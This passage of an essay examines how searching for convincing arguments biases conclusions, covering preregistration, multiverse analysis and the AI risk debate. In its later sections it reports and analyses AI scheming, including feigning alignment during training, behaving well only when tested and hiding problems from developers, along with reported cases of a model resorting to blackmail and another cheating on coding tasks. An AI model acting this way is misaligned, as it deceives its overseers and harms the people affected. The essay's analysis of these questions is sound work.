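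Moorean replies have limits too, because common sense can't always override a philosophical argument. Bryan Frances's *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* lists a long series of statements that each sound obviously true. The first is that anyone with less than one cent is not rich. The second is that if this is so, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich either, and the series continues in this way up to a trillion dollars. Together the statements imply that nobody with less than a trillion dollars is rich, which is obviously false. At least one piece of common sense must therefore be wrong, although the proof doesn't show which.

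### Discounts that could dismiss anything

The most serious objection to all these policies is that people can use them against any argument they dislike. Fantl discusses one he calls the "here-we-go-again" induction. Many arguments for racist or sexist conclusions once seemed convincing and later turned out to be wrong, so perhaps people should discount new ones without studying them. He would like some version of this to work, but worries that it justifies too much. Opponents of abortion can dismiss arguments for it by comparing them with old arguments for slavery. Many scientific arguments that once seemed flawless have also turned out to be wrong, so people could use the same reasoning to dismiss current science.

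Trusting respectable opinion doesn't solve the problem either. A law student who had been researching the history of eugenics commented on *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Alexander accepts that his policy has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

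Discounting an argument because of its origin may be a mistake, since a claim can be true however someone came to argue for it, and an argument's quality doesn't seem to depend on the motives of the person presenting it. Fantl is still inclined to discount some apparently flawless arguments from biased sources, such as people paid by tobacco companies, but says he has no decisive argument for doing so.

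A company with money at stake can pay for fifty attempts to support a claim and publish the best. The motive matters because it affects how many attempts the company probably made. If the company would have found an equally convincing argument whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the hearer should return to the probability she gave the claim before hearing the argument.

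Learning that an argument came from a long search can cancel the support it gave its conclusion. It should not make a reader less confident in the conclusion than she was before she heard the argument, unless she also knows about failed attempts to support it. If a tobacco company paid for an argument that smoking is safe, that is a reason to ignore the argument, but the evidence that smoking causes cancer has to come from elsewhere.

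A reader should not discount what she can check for herself. If a paid advocate names ten witnesses to a murder, and she confirms that all ten independently saw it, his fee hardly matters. Likewise, if a reliable checker has accepted a proof, it hardly matters if that proof was the fiftieth attempt.

The discount for search size depends on how many attempts someone probably made and how often false claims would pass, so a hearer can't use it to dismiss every argument. She also has to apply it to arguments she likes. If a claim and its denial have each had fifty advocates, with the same success rates as before, a convincing argument has a ratio of 1.08 if it supports the claim and 1/1.08 if it opposes it. Someone who hears one of each should be exactly as sure as she was at the start.

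## Procedures that protect a search from its own result

Someone who wants to know the truth can count the arguments she has tried, while a persuader's audience has to guess how many he tried. She can also arrange her search so that a false conclusion is less likely to survive it. Searching misleads people because their errors in judging arguments vary, the search keeps only the most convincing argument, and the conclusion stays the same whatever turns up. A good procedure changes at least one of these conditions.

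### Fixing the plan before looking

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the method and the planned analysis before looking at the data. A researcher who has committed herself to one analysis can't run twenty and report only the most convincing. A good plan also includes a rule for when to stop collecting data. The man who repeated his home test until he got a healthy result would have done better to decide beforehand on three tests and count them all.

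A researcher can still hide a disappointing study, and a journal can still reject it. Registered reports remove most of the incentive to hide it and the journal's chance to reject it for its results. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes how they work:

1. The researcher sends a journal the introduction and methods before collecting data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and the design can answer it.
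3. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper however the results turn out.
4. The researcher follows the plan and may add exploratory analyses at the end.

The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

Registered reports support their authors' hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using the first hypothesis in each of 223 psychology papers. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) compared registered reports with ordinary papers from the same journals and period, and counted every hypothesis that the results at least partly supported. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found only ten registered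 reports to study in sport science. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) examined a parapsychology journal that tried an early version of the format starting in 1976.

| Comparison | Positive results in registered reports | Positive results in ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first hypothesis (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, health and related fields, average per paper (O'Mahony) | 46% | 78% |
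| Sport science, all hypotheses (Tsai and colleagues) | 54% | 79% |
| Parapsychology, all tests (Wiseman and colleagues) | 8% | 28% |

Researchers chose the format themselves in all these comparisons, so the format alone may not explain the gap. They may use registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. The gap in sport science also shrank to 70% against 86% when Tsai and colleagues counted only first hypotheses, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Fewer positive results are an improvement only if the missing ones were false.

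The parapsychology journal helps with this last problem. If nobody has psychic powers, every hypothesis in it was false, and about 5% of honest tests should have succeeded by chance. The 8% rate in registered reports is consistent with that, but the 28% rate in the other papers is not. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report a similar gap for a parapsychology registry that opened in 2012, where 16% of results were significant in registered studies, compared with 46.6% in others. Even 16% is more than chance should produce, so registration probably didn't remove every source of error.

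### Plans that constrain nobody

Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but there was no sign that their analyses were less selective.

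One reason is that researchers often don't follow their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a check of 92 published studies of brain activity that had registered plans. Only 15 had followed them completely. Peter Clayson, who led the check, thinks busy researchers simply neglect to report small changes.

Other plans are so vague that no analysis would violate them. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from economics trials. Many registrations contained no analysis plan, or too little detail to limit the researchers' later choices. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs of selective analysis, but trials with a complete plan showed significantly fewer. A plan is detailed enough if a stranger could carry out the analysis from it without asking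 questions.

### Giving the opposite conclusion an equal search

A person thinking through a decision can stop treating the conclusion as fixed and consider the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this with people who held strong views on the death penalty and read studies of whether it deters crime. Some were told to be as fair as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same if its results had pointed the other way. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. The result was the same in a second experiment, about judging personality. The two experiments had 150 participants in total.

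Later work supports the method. People's estimates tend to stay close to any number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reduced this effect among experts in a real-world setting by having them list reasons why the number was wrong. Babcock and colleagues, who ran the experiments on the motorcycle lawsuit, had some pairs of students list the weaknesses of their own cases before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. General reminders to be neutral had no detectable effect on Spamann's law students, so giving people a specific task seems to matter.

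The two searches have to be about equally thorough. Suppose again that arguments have a merit of 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one, and that the judge's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. She compares the best argument on each side and believes the stronger:

| Arguments tried for the false answer | Arguments tried for the true answer | Chance that she believes the true answer |
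|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15% |

Two long searches produce errors of about the same size, which mostly cancel. If she makes only a token search for arguments on the other side, she remains confidently wrong, and she may trust the result more because she thinks she considered both sides. The 98% figure also assumes that errors are normally distributed. If a few errors are enormous, the side that happens to find one will win.

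### Reporting every attempt

A log of failures shows what a search discarded, though it doesn't stop the search from selecting. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 successes and 24 failures, and would think that two thirds had succeeded. A complete register of trials would show them that only half had. A person working alone can keep a notebook for the same purpose, and use its numbers to work out how much to discount the result they selected.

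Multiverse analysis goes further by running every reasonable analysis and reporting all the results. One way to display them is a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the choices that produced it.

Defensible choices in analysis can change a result considerably. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. In total, 457 analysts took part, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave almost the same number as the original. More of them, 74%, supported the original conclusion, while 24% showed no effect or nothing clear and 2% showed the opposite. These analysts had no obvious reason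 to prefer a particular answer, but someone with such a reason could try several analyses and stop at the one she liked.

In another project, 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The estimates from their 1,253 models ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argued that the estimates varied with the teams' politics. A significant negative effect appeared in 11.9% of models by anti-immigration teams, compared with 2.8% of those by pro-immigration teams.

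Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that the link depended on a coding error that effectively left out four teams. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 of their 84 alternative models showed no significant link. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied making a coding error and stood by their conclusion. The link looks fragile, since their own paper shows that the average estimates barely differed until they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines. But nobody disputes that the teams' answers varied widely, which a reader who saw only one team's model would not have known.

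Some of the spread in such projects comes from vague questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* mentions a many-analysts study of football referees in which sociologists later identified four readings of the question. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, point out that researchers also disagree about which analyses are reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternative analyses can hide a real effect, and that AI-generated multiverses could give a dishonest researcher more results to choose from.

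AI has made the method far less laborious. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) estimates that one human many-analysts study took roughly 27 person-years of work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse 324 papers. One agent fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran one, and no agent checked its own work. Without rules like these, the agents could have searched for a list that gave a particular answer.

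### Testing the winner on something new

Retesting the best-scoring candidate on fresh data removes the part of its score that came from luck in the old data. When researchers repeated a large set of published social science studies, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the repeats. Some drop was inevitable because they had chosen to repeat studies with positive results.

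The new data provides an independent test only the first time it is used. A researcher who tries a different analysis on it after each failure is searching again, and so is a writer who shows ten drafts to the same friend. A reader who has seen none of the drafts and doesn't know which conclusion the writer wants is a better test of the argument, though she may share some of the friend's weaknesses.

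A prediction tests an argument against an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's entrepreneur chose his story to fit the past, which favoured it over the true story by a factor of five. His story gives the next start-up an 80% chance of success, compared with 57% under the true one, so one more success would favour it by only 1.4 to 1. He would need seven successes in a row to gain the same factor of five from predictions. He must also state his story beforehand and keep to it, or he could move the turning point again after the next failure.

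### Paying someone to find the flaw

A critic then searches for the errors that made the winning argument convincing. There is little direct evidence of how well this works when the critic is paid. The American Council on Science and Health's *Why Policy Needs a Research Red Team*, an opinion piece from an advocacy group, cites Borjas and Breznau's result as a reason to hire critics for policy research, but that result may well be open to challenge itself.

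A critic paid to find a flaw also has a fixed conclusion. In an invented example, he objects to 95% of unsound arguments and 90% of sound ones, so his objection favours unsoundness by only 1.06 to 1. Paying him only for errors that the author can confirm, such as a wrong figure or a misquoted source, makes his report more informative. If he finds such an error in 60% of unsound arguments and 10% of sound ones, finding one favours unsoundness by 6 to 1, and finding none favours soundness by a little over 2 to 1. In the immigration dispute, anyone with the data can check whether the analysis used four particular teams. It is harder to settle whether the analysis should have adjusted for academic discipline, and paying a critic would not settle that question.

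### What caution costs

Every extra test also rejects some true claims. If an argument for a true claim passes a test 30% of the time and one for a false claim 5% of the time, requiring two independent passes raises the likelihood ratio from 6 to 36, but only 9% of the true claims get through instead of 30%. Requiring both passes is sensible before approving a drug, but it rejects too many true claims when choosing which idea to explore next.

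Registered reports suit some questions badly. The 2026 guidelines of the *Journal of Consumer Research* require a paper to be worth publishing whatever its results, and warn that speculative questions fit the format poorly. The format doesn't seem to make published work dull, however. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports much more rigorous than ordinary papers and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The comparison leaves out any ideas that researchers never proposed because the format discouraged them.

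Researchers can also game preregistration. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026) argues that scientists in crowded fields have a reason to register designs that differ from published ones, and that this fills the literature with careful studies that contradict one another.

### A month of reasons for free school breakfasts

In an invented case, a researcher in a city's education department favours free school breakfasts and has spent a month looking for evidence that they improve attendance. She claims in her draft memo that they raise it by 2 percentage points. She can no longer preregister her search, but she can still correct much of the bias it introduced.

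She first lists every analysis she tried. Two measures of attendance, three comparison groups and four periods made 24 analyses, and the 2-point result came from the most favourable one. A colleague who hasn't seen the results tells her that one comparison group, private schools, is unsuitable. The results of the remaining 16 analyses range from −0.7 to 2 points, with a median of 0.6.

Next she looks for reasons to think that breakfasts don't help. She can spare only two weeks, half the time she spent looking for reasons to think they do, so she decides that if the two cases seem about equally strong, she will count that against her own side. She finds that several of the breakfast schools had appointed new head teachers in the same year, which could explain the improvement. A statistician, paid for each error she can confirm, finds that two schools were entered twice. Removing the duplicates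 cuts her best figure from 2 points to 1.6.

She can't separate the effect of the breakfasts from that of the head teachers using the old data, so she asks for new data. The city plans to offer breakfasts at 80 schools and agrees to choose 40 by lottery to start first. She predicts an attendance gain of at least 1 point and registers a single analysis to run after one term. Changes in attendance vary between schools with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the standard error of the comparison is 2 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 0.45 points.

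The measured gain is 0.5 points, with a 95% range from −0.4 to 1.4. That rules out the 2 points in her draft but not the 1 point she predicted. It also doesn't show that breakfasts have no effect. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many schools. Meanwhile, 40 schools have gone a term without breakfasts, so their pupils have missed a benefit if the policy works.

She puts the lottery result in the memo and the 24 earlier analyses in an appendix. She still favours the breakfasts because some children arrive hungry, which she can check by counting them.

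## Were the arguments in the AI risk debate built from their conclusions?

The researcher in the breakfast example could list every analysis she had tried. Nobody can do that for a public debate in which thousands of people have looked for arguments over several decades. Some participants in the AI risk debate warn that AI systems more capable than humans could pursue goals nobody intended, and kill or disempower everyone. Others consider this too unlikely to guide policy. People on both sides accuse their opponents of starting from the conclusion, an accusation that combines three charges:

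| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion came before the arguments | People replace their arguments but stay equally confident | People changed sides against their own hopes, or lost confidence when an argument failed |
| Interests keep the conclusion in place | Beliefs follow money, careers or friendships | People held the belief before they had the interest, or hold it at a cost |
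| Audiences pass on only the arguments that catch | Appealing arguments spread whether or not they are sound | Dull arguments and strong objections spread too |

### How the case for catastrophe changed

Until about 2014, the detailed case for catastrophe came mostly from Yudkowsky's essays and then from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) described the usual scenario. A single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Its makers give it a simple goal, such as producing paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to achieve it.

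In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) showed how much of Bostrom's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without the jump, one system would have trouble overpowering all the others. Developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems, and would probably catch some of them clumsily trying to hide their goals. By 2019 the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the jump from their arguments but still worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes human values. Most of these newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's.

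The number of arguments also grew. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six arguments among people at one conference, and a person could accept any of them while rejecting the rest. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, listed ten.

Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. Suppose someone has 10% confidence in a conclusion, and an argument with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises it to 40%. If the argument fails, she should return to 10%, and only a new argument that is just as strong would justify 40% again. She might find one by luck once, but if she stays at 40% through several replacements, she probably isn't basing her confidence on the arguments.

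Yudkowsky's history counts against the charge that he built his arguments from their conclusion, because he didn't start out believing it. In the late 1990s he wanted people to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, and in 2000 he helped found an institute to do it. He expected the AI's intelligence to make it good. Within a few years he had decided that this was wrong and that the project he had been promoting could kill everyone. His change of mind is weaker evidence about people who joined him afterwards, or about the arguments he has added since.

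The arguments may also have shifted partly because new people joined the community, rather than because individuals swapped one argument for another. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* points out that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main danger, but nobody counted them as part of the same community.

Honest inquirers also revise their arguments, and some people who worry about AI have published objections to their own case. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the standard argument. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* says the variety of arguments is normal in a young field, but is also a reason not to assign a high probability to catastrophe. It describes a common core of five claims: a superintelligent AI will pursue goals, those goals will differ from what people want, the AI will hide the difference during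 training, it will later act on its goals, and the result will be bad. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* comes closer to what critics have in mind. Its author thinks the arguments on both sides are bad but the pessimists' conclusion is probably true, and then offers a new argument for it. He may have sensible general grounds for his belief, but the new argument can't be one of them if he found it after forming that belief.

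In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), Garfinkel told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris that the newer arguments about AI risk often consisted of a few recent blog posts, and that he wouldn't want those posts to be the whole case for spending millions of dollars. He still supported expanding the field, because the risks were plausible and very few people were studying them.

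### How the reasons for dismissal changed

Sceptics' reasons have changed too. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem was too distant to work on. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that AI may become very powerful, but expect developers to make it safe by releasing successive versions and fixing problems as they appear.

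Anyone who dismissed the risk mainly because powerful AI was far away should have become more worried as AI improved. If they instead found a new reason and stayed just as calm, that would be justification drift. But Ng and Barnett are different people, so comparing them doesn't show that either one drifted. Sceptics deserve this defence as much as the people Adamczewski described.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct some of the arguments that sceptics make in the media, including that people will have many opportunities to intervene before a disaster and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The distraction argument could be a good reason to talk about something else, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small, since a real danger can distract people from other real dangers.

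### Arguments that fit any conclusion

An argument deserves suspicion if the same pattern of reasoning would support false conclusions just as easily. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope make this objection to an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in a report on scheming. An AI schemes if it pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

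Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning implies neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems using numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every rule that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. By that reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Garfinkel made a similar point about aeroplanes. Only one combination of open and closed windows has every window closed, yet engineers don't build planes that fly with a window open.

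We learn little from counting possibilities unless something selects among them roughly at random. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, that there are many ways for a model to become a schemer and so the possibility deserves some weight. He calls it "not especially principled". People who worry about scheming also object that engineers worked for years to make networks generalize well, so that success doesn't show that training will avoid scheming without similar effort. This objection is reasonable, but it only leaves scheming possible and doesn't support the claim that scheming is likely because there are more ways to do it.

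Sceptics also use arguments that would prove too much. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell accuses his colleagues of "various forms of denial". He mocks the argument that superhuman AI won't take over the world because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't done so. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, that cars, planes and electricity all became safer as engineers fixed problems. But they chose those examples, and an opponent could choose passenger airships, which people largely abandoned after a series of disasters. To learn anything from past technologies, one would have to decide which ones resemble AI before checking how they turned out.

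### Predictions and observed behaviour

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange goals that nobody can predict, and that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues call this argument untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that chatbots' good behavior in millions of conversations shows little about their motives, because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

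Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss good behaviour by AIs but count bad behaviour as evidence. Their online appendix includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Treating the two differently can be consistent, even though it looks like choosing evidence to suit a conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI with dangerous goals misbehaves in 1% of tests and a safe one in 0.1%. One misbehaviour then favours danger by 10 to 1, while one good performance favours safety by only about 1.009 to 1 (0.999/0.99).

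If the tests were independent, about 250 good performances would offset the evidence from one misbehaviour, so a list of bad cases means little without the number of tests. But it would be a mistake to count every friendly conversation as separate evidence. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a thousand good performances may be little more informative than one.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the cases support the opposite theory, because blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, not signs of alien goals. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that hardly any person would start playing Hitler because of an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and also mentions several models' unexplained fascination with spirals. Most kinds of bad behaviour have some human precedent, so the "human drives" theory could explain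 almost any case after the fact, which is the same weakness that Barnett and colleagues find in its rival.

S.K. argues that no AI has tried to take over because no current model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is plausible, but it only makes the absence of attempts uninformative. Explaining why evidence is missing doesn't support a theory, just as a conspiracy theory gains no support from the claim that the plotters control the investigators.

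Barnett and colleagues make a testable claim that they expect a long period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't defeat humanity, and in which developers notice and correct problems. S.K. thinks more capable systems may hide their problems better, as in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Both sides could state in advance how often they expect models to deceive their developers as capabilities grow, and what result would change their minds.

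Gyges argues in *Against doom and Pause AI* that pessimists should already have become less worried, because modern AI needs too much electricity to grow explosively in somebody's basement and because language models absorb human values fairly easily. He would worry more if future algorithms or computers became much more efficient. A commenter replies that many pessimists did change their main scenario, to one in which a leading company gradually loses control. But they still predict a bad outcome, so Garfinkel's complaint about drift could still apply to them.

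### Money, careers and politics

The usual financial accusation against people who warn about AI is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. An established AI company might welcome expensive safety requirements because smaller rivals couldn't afford them.

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) drew this accusation. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a company that sells AI models, wrote that today's systems contain something complex that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

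The timing counts against the idea that Anthropic's interests created its founders' worries. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016, about five years before he helped found the company. The charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares either, because they want everyone to stop developing such systems, which would leave no market to capture. Still, their reputations and donations depend on the danger being real. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers who examined the sceptics' arguments, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

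The sceptics' interests are at least as easy to find. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, and they open their essay by saying that critics think this will destroy the world. Companies with money at stake are also paying for political persuasion on both sides. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

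These facts don't show whether the interests produced the beliefs, because people also choose work that suits what they already think. Someone who expects AI to be safe is more likely to start a company like Mechanize, and someone who fears it is more likely to join a safety group. The debating experiments suggest that having a position to defend can change people's beliefs within minutes. Years in a job might change them more, but no experiment has tested this by randomly assigning people to AI careers.

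### Which arguments spread

People who have studied the arguments for AI risk closely often believe them. *But have they engaged with the arguments?* explains how this could happen even if the arguments were wrong. Suppose an argument has five steps, and at each step 30% of the remaining readers disagree and stop reading. Only 17% (0.7^5) reach the end, and all of them accept the argument. When a sceptic explains which step she rejected, they all disagree with her. They may take this as a sign that nobody who understands the subject shares her doubt, but the readers who shared it had already stopped reading.

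This makes agreement among the remaining readers weak evidence, unless many more readers would stay for a sound case than for an unsound one. Garfinkel noticed a related problem in 2018. People had searched much more thoroughly for arguments in favour of AI risk than for objections, because sceptical AI researchers rarely wrote detailed replies and other sceptics were afraid of sounding ignorant. The fact that the early arguments survived a few weak objections was therefore little evidence that they were sound. The imbalance doesn't prove bias, though, since there are also more good arguments for a round Earth than for a flat one.

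Gyges thinks people believe in doom mainly because it is "a compelling meme", an idea that spreads well. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies the same kind of explanation to the other side. It suggests that because the risks of AI are painful to think about, people may welcome ideologies in which replacing humanity with AI is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Both accounts are plausible, but they are weak because similar ones could be given for almost any popular belief. Frightening ideas spread because they grab attention, and comforting ones because they bring relief. To test such an explanation, researchers would have to measure whether the arguments that spread are more appealing, or less sound, than those that don't.

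In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is evidence against the distraction argument, at least as a claim about public worry. Government attention and research money might still move from present harms to catastrophic risks.

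Different arguments may persuade specialists and the public. In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for people in their field over more philosophical ones. Grace and Young also invited readers to rate their ten arguments in online polls, but people who answer polls on a blog about AI risk aren't typical of the public.

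None of these tests shows that either side found its main arguments by trying many and keeping the most convincing. Hoes and Gilardi compared broad themes, and Gates and Burns rated existing essays. A campaign group could easily run a larger search with the methods political advertisers already use and publish only the winning message.

### Ranking a hundred threats

Estimates of AI risk could be far too high even if everyone involved were honest. The blogger titotal, who had simulated the ranking of charities, applied the optimizer's curse to existential threats in a second model in 2026. The model works like this:

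1. Draw the true probabilities that 100 threats will wipe out humanity. Each is 10⁻⁷/*u*, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, so most are tiny and a few are much larger.
2. Multiply each probability by a random error, 10 to the power of *e*, where *e* is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the estimates are then within a factor of 100 of the truth.
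3. Reduce any estimate above 100% to 100%, and pick the threat with the highest estimate.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

The top threat typically seemed to have about a 1% chance of causing extinction, but its true chance was around one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. The size of the errors explains most of this. The largest of 100 normal errors averages 2.51 standard deviations, which here is a factor of about 100,000. The simulated figure is somewhat lower, partly because some of the top threat's lead over the others is real.

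| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1,000,000 times |
| 100 threats, with estimates on average 1,000 times too low | still roughly 10 times or more |

Comparing threats by their estimated danger also unfairly favors the less certain ones. In another version, half the threats had errors of one order of magnitude and half had errors of two orders. The top threat in the less certain half typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other half, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal argues that if Ord's AI estimate was much less certain than his nuclear one, he could reasonably have concluded that nuclear war was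 the greater danger.

The result depends heavily on the assumed true probabilities, as titotal acknowledges. The sizes of earthquakes, floods and terrorist attacks roughly follow this kind of distribution, but those are events of one type, and the model compares different types of threat. There are no past human extinctions to check it against. The chosen numbers also make a serious threat almost impossible. Each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a true probability above 1%, so the chance that any of the hundred does is about 0.1%. A reader who thinks AI might well be that dangerous already disagrees with the model's assumptions. titotal chose the scale to produce realistic-looking estimates, and with errors as large as the model assumes, much higher true probabilities would push many estimates past 100%. This justifies the scale only if people's actual errors are that large.

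Another objection is that groups making independent errors should rank different threats highest, yet AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases keep appearing near the top. titotal replies that the groups influenced one another and could have inherited the same early mistake. Shared errors would explain the agreement, but it is hard to tell whether the groups agree because they share an error or because they are right. Errors that affected all threats alike would also weaken the curse.

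Many people who worry about AI read an argument about it and found it convincing, without ever ranking a hundred threats. titotal answers that they read about AI rather than supervolcanoes because someone else had already ranked AI highly. This is probably true of many newcomers, but Yudkowsky began to worry while trying to build the technology. Further research could also correct an early overestimate. titotal doubts that debate does this well, and cites a forecasting tournament in which few participants changed their minds. Experiments on real AI systems are better evidence than debate, although they can't measure the probability of extinction directly.

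The model concerns how threats are ranked, and its evaluator is careful and has no favourite threat. If titotal is right, the estimates would need correcting even if every AI safety researcher were sincere. The model doesn't imply that people should ignore the threats, and titotal supports guarding against several of them because a disaster can be terrible without killing everyone.

### What the charges could establish

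As with the tobacco company's argument, proving that arguments were built from their conclusion can at most return people to what they believed before they heard those arguments. In this debate, that could make people either less worried or more worried. Someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 30% because of a book should go back to 5%, and someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 5% because of an industry campaign should go back to 30%.

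Showing that one side reasoned backwards therefore gives no support to the other. A reader who sets aside the suspect arguments and shares titotal's starting assumptions would return to a probability of something like one in a million. Another might start much higher, reasoning that humans dominate other species by being more intelligent and that something more intelligent could do the same to humans. Neither estimate comes from the suspect arguments, so exposing the motives behind them can't show which estimate is right.

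The charges also don't affect evidence that readers can check, such as the network that learned to add or the tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail.
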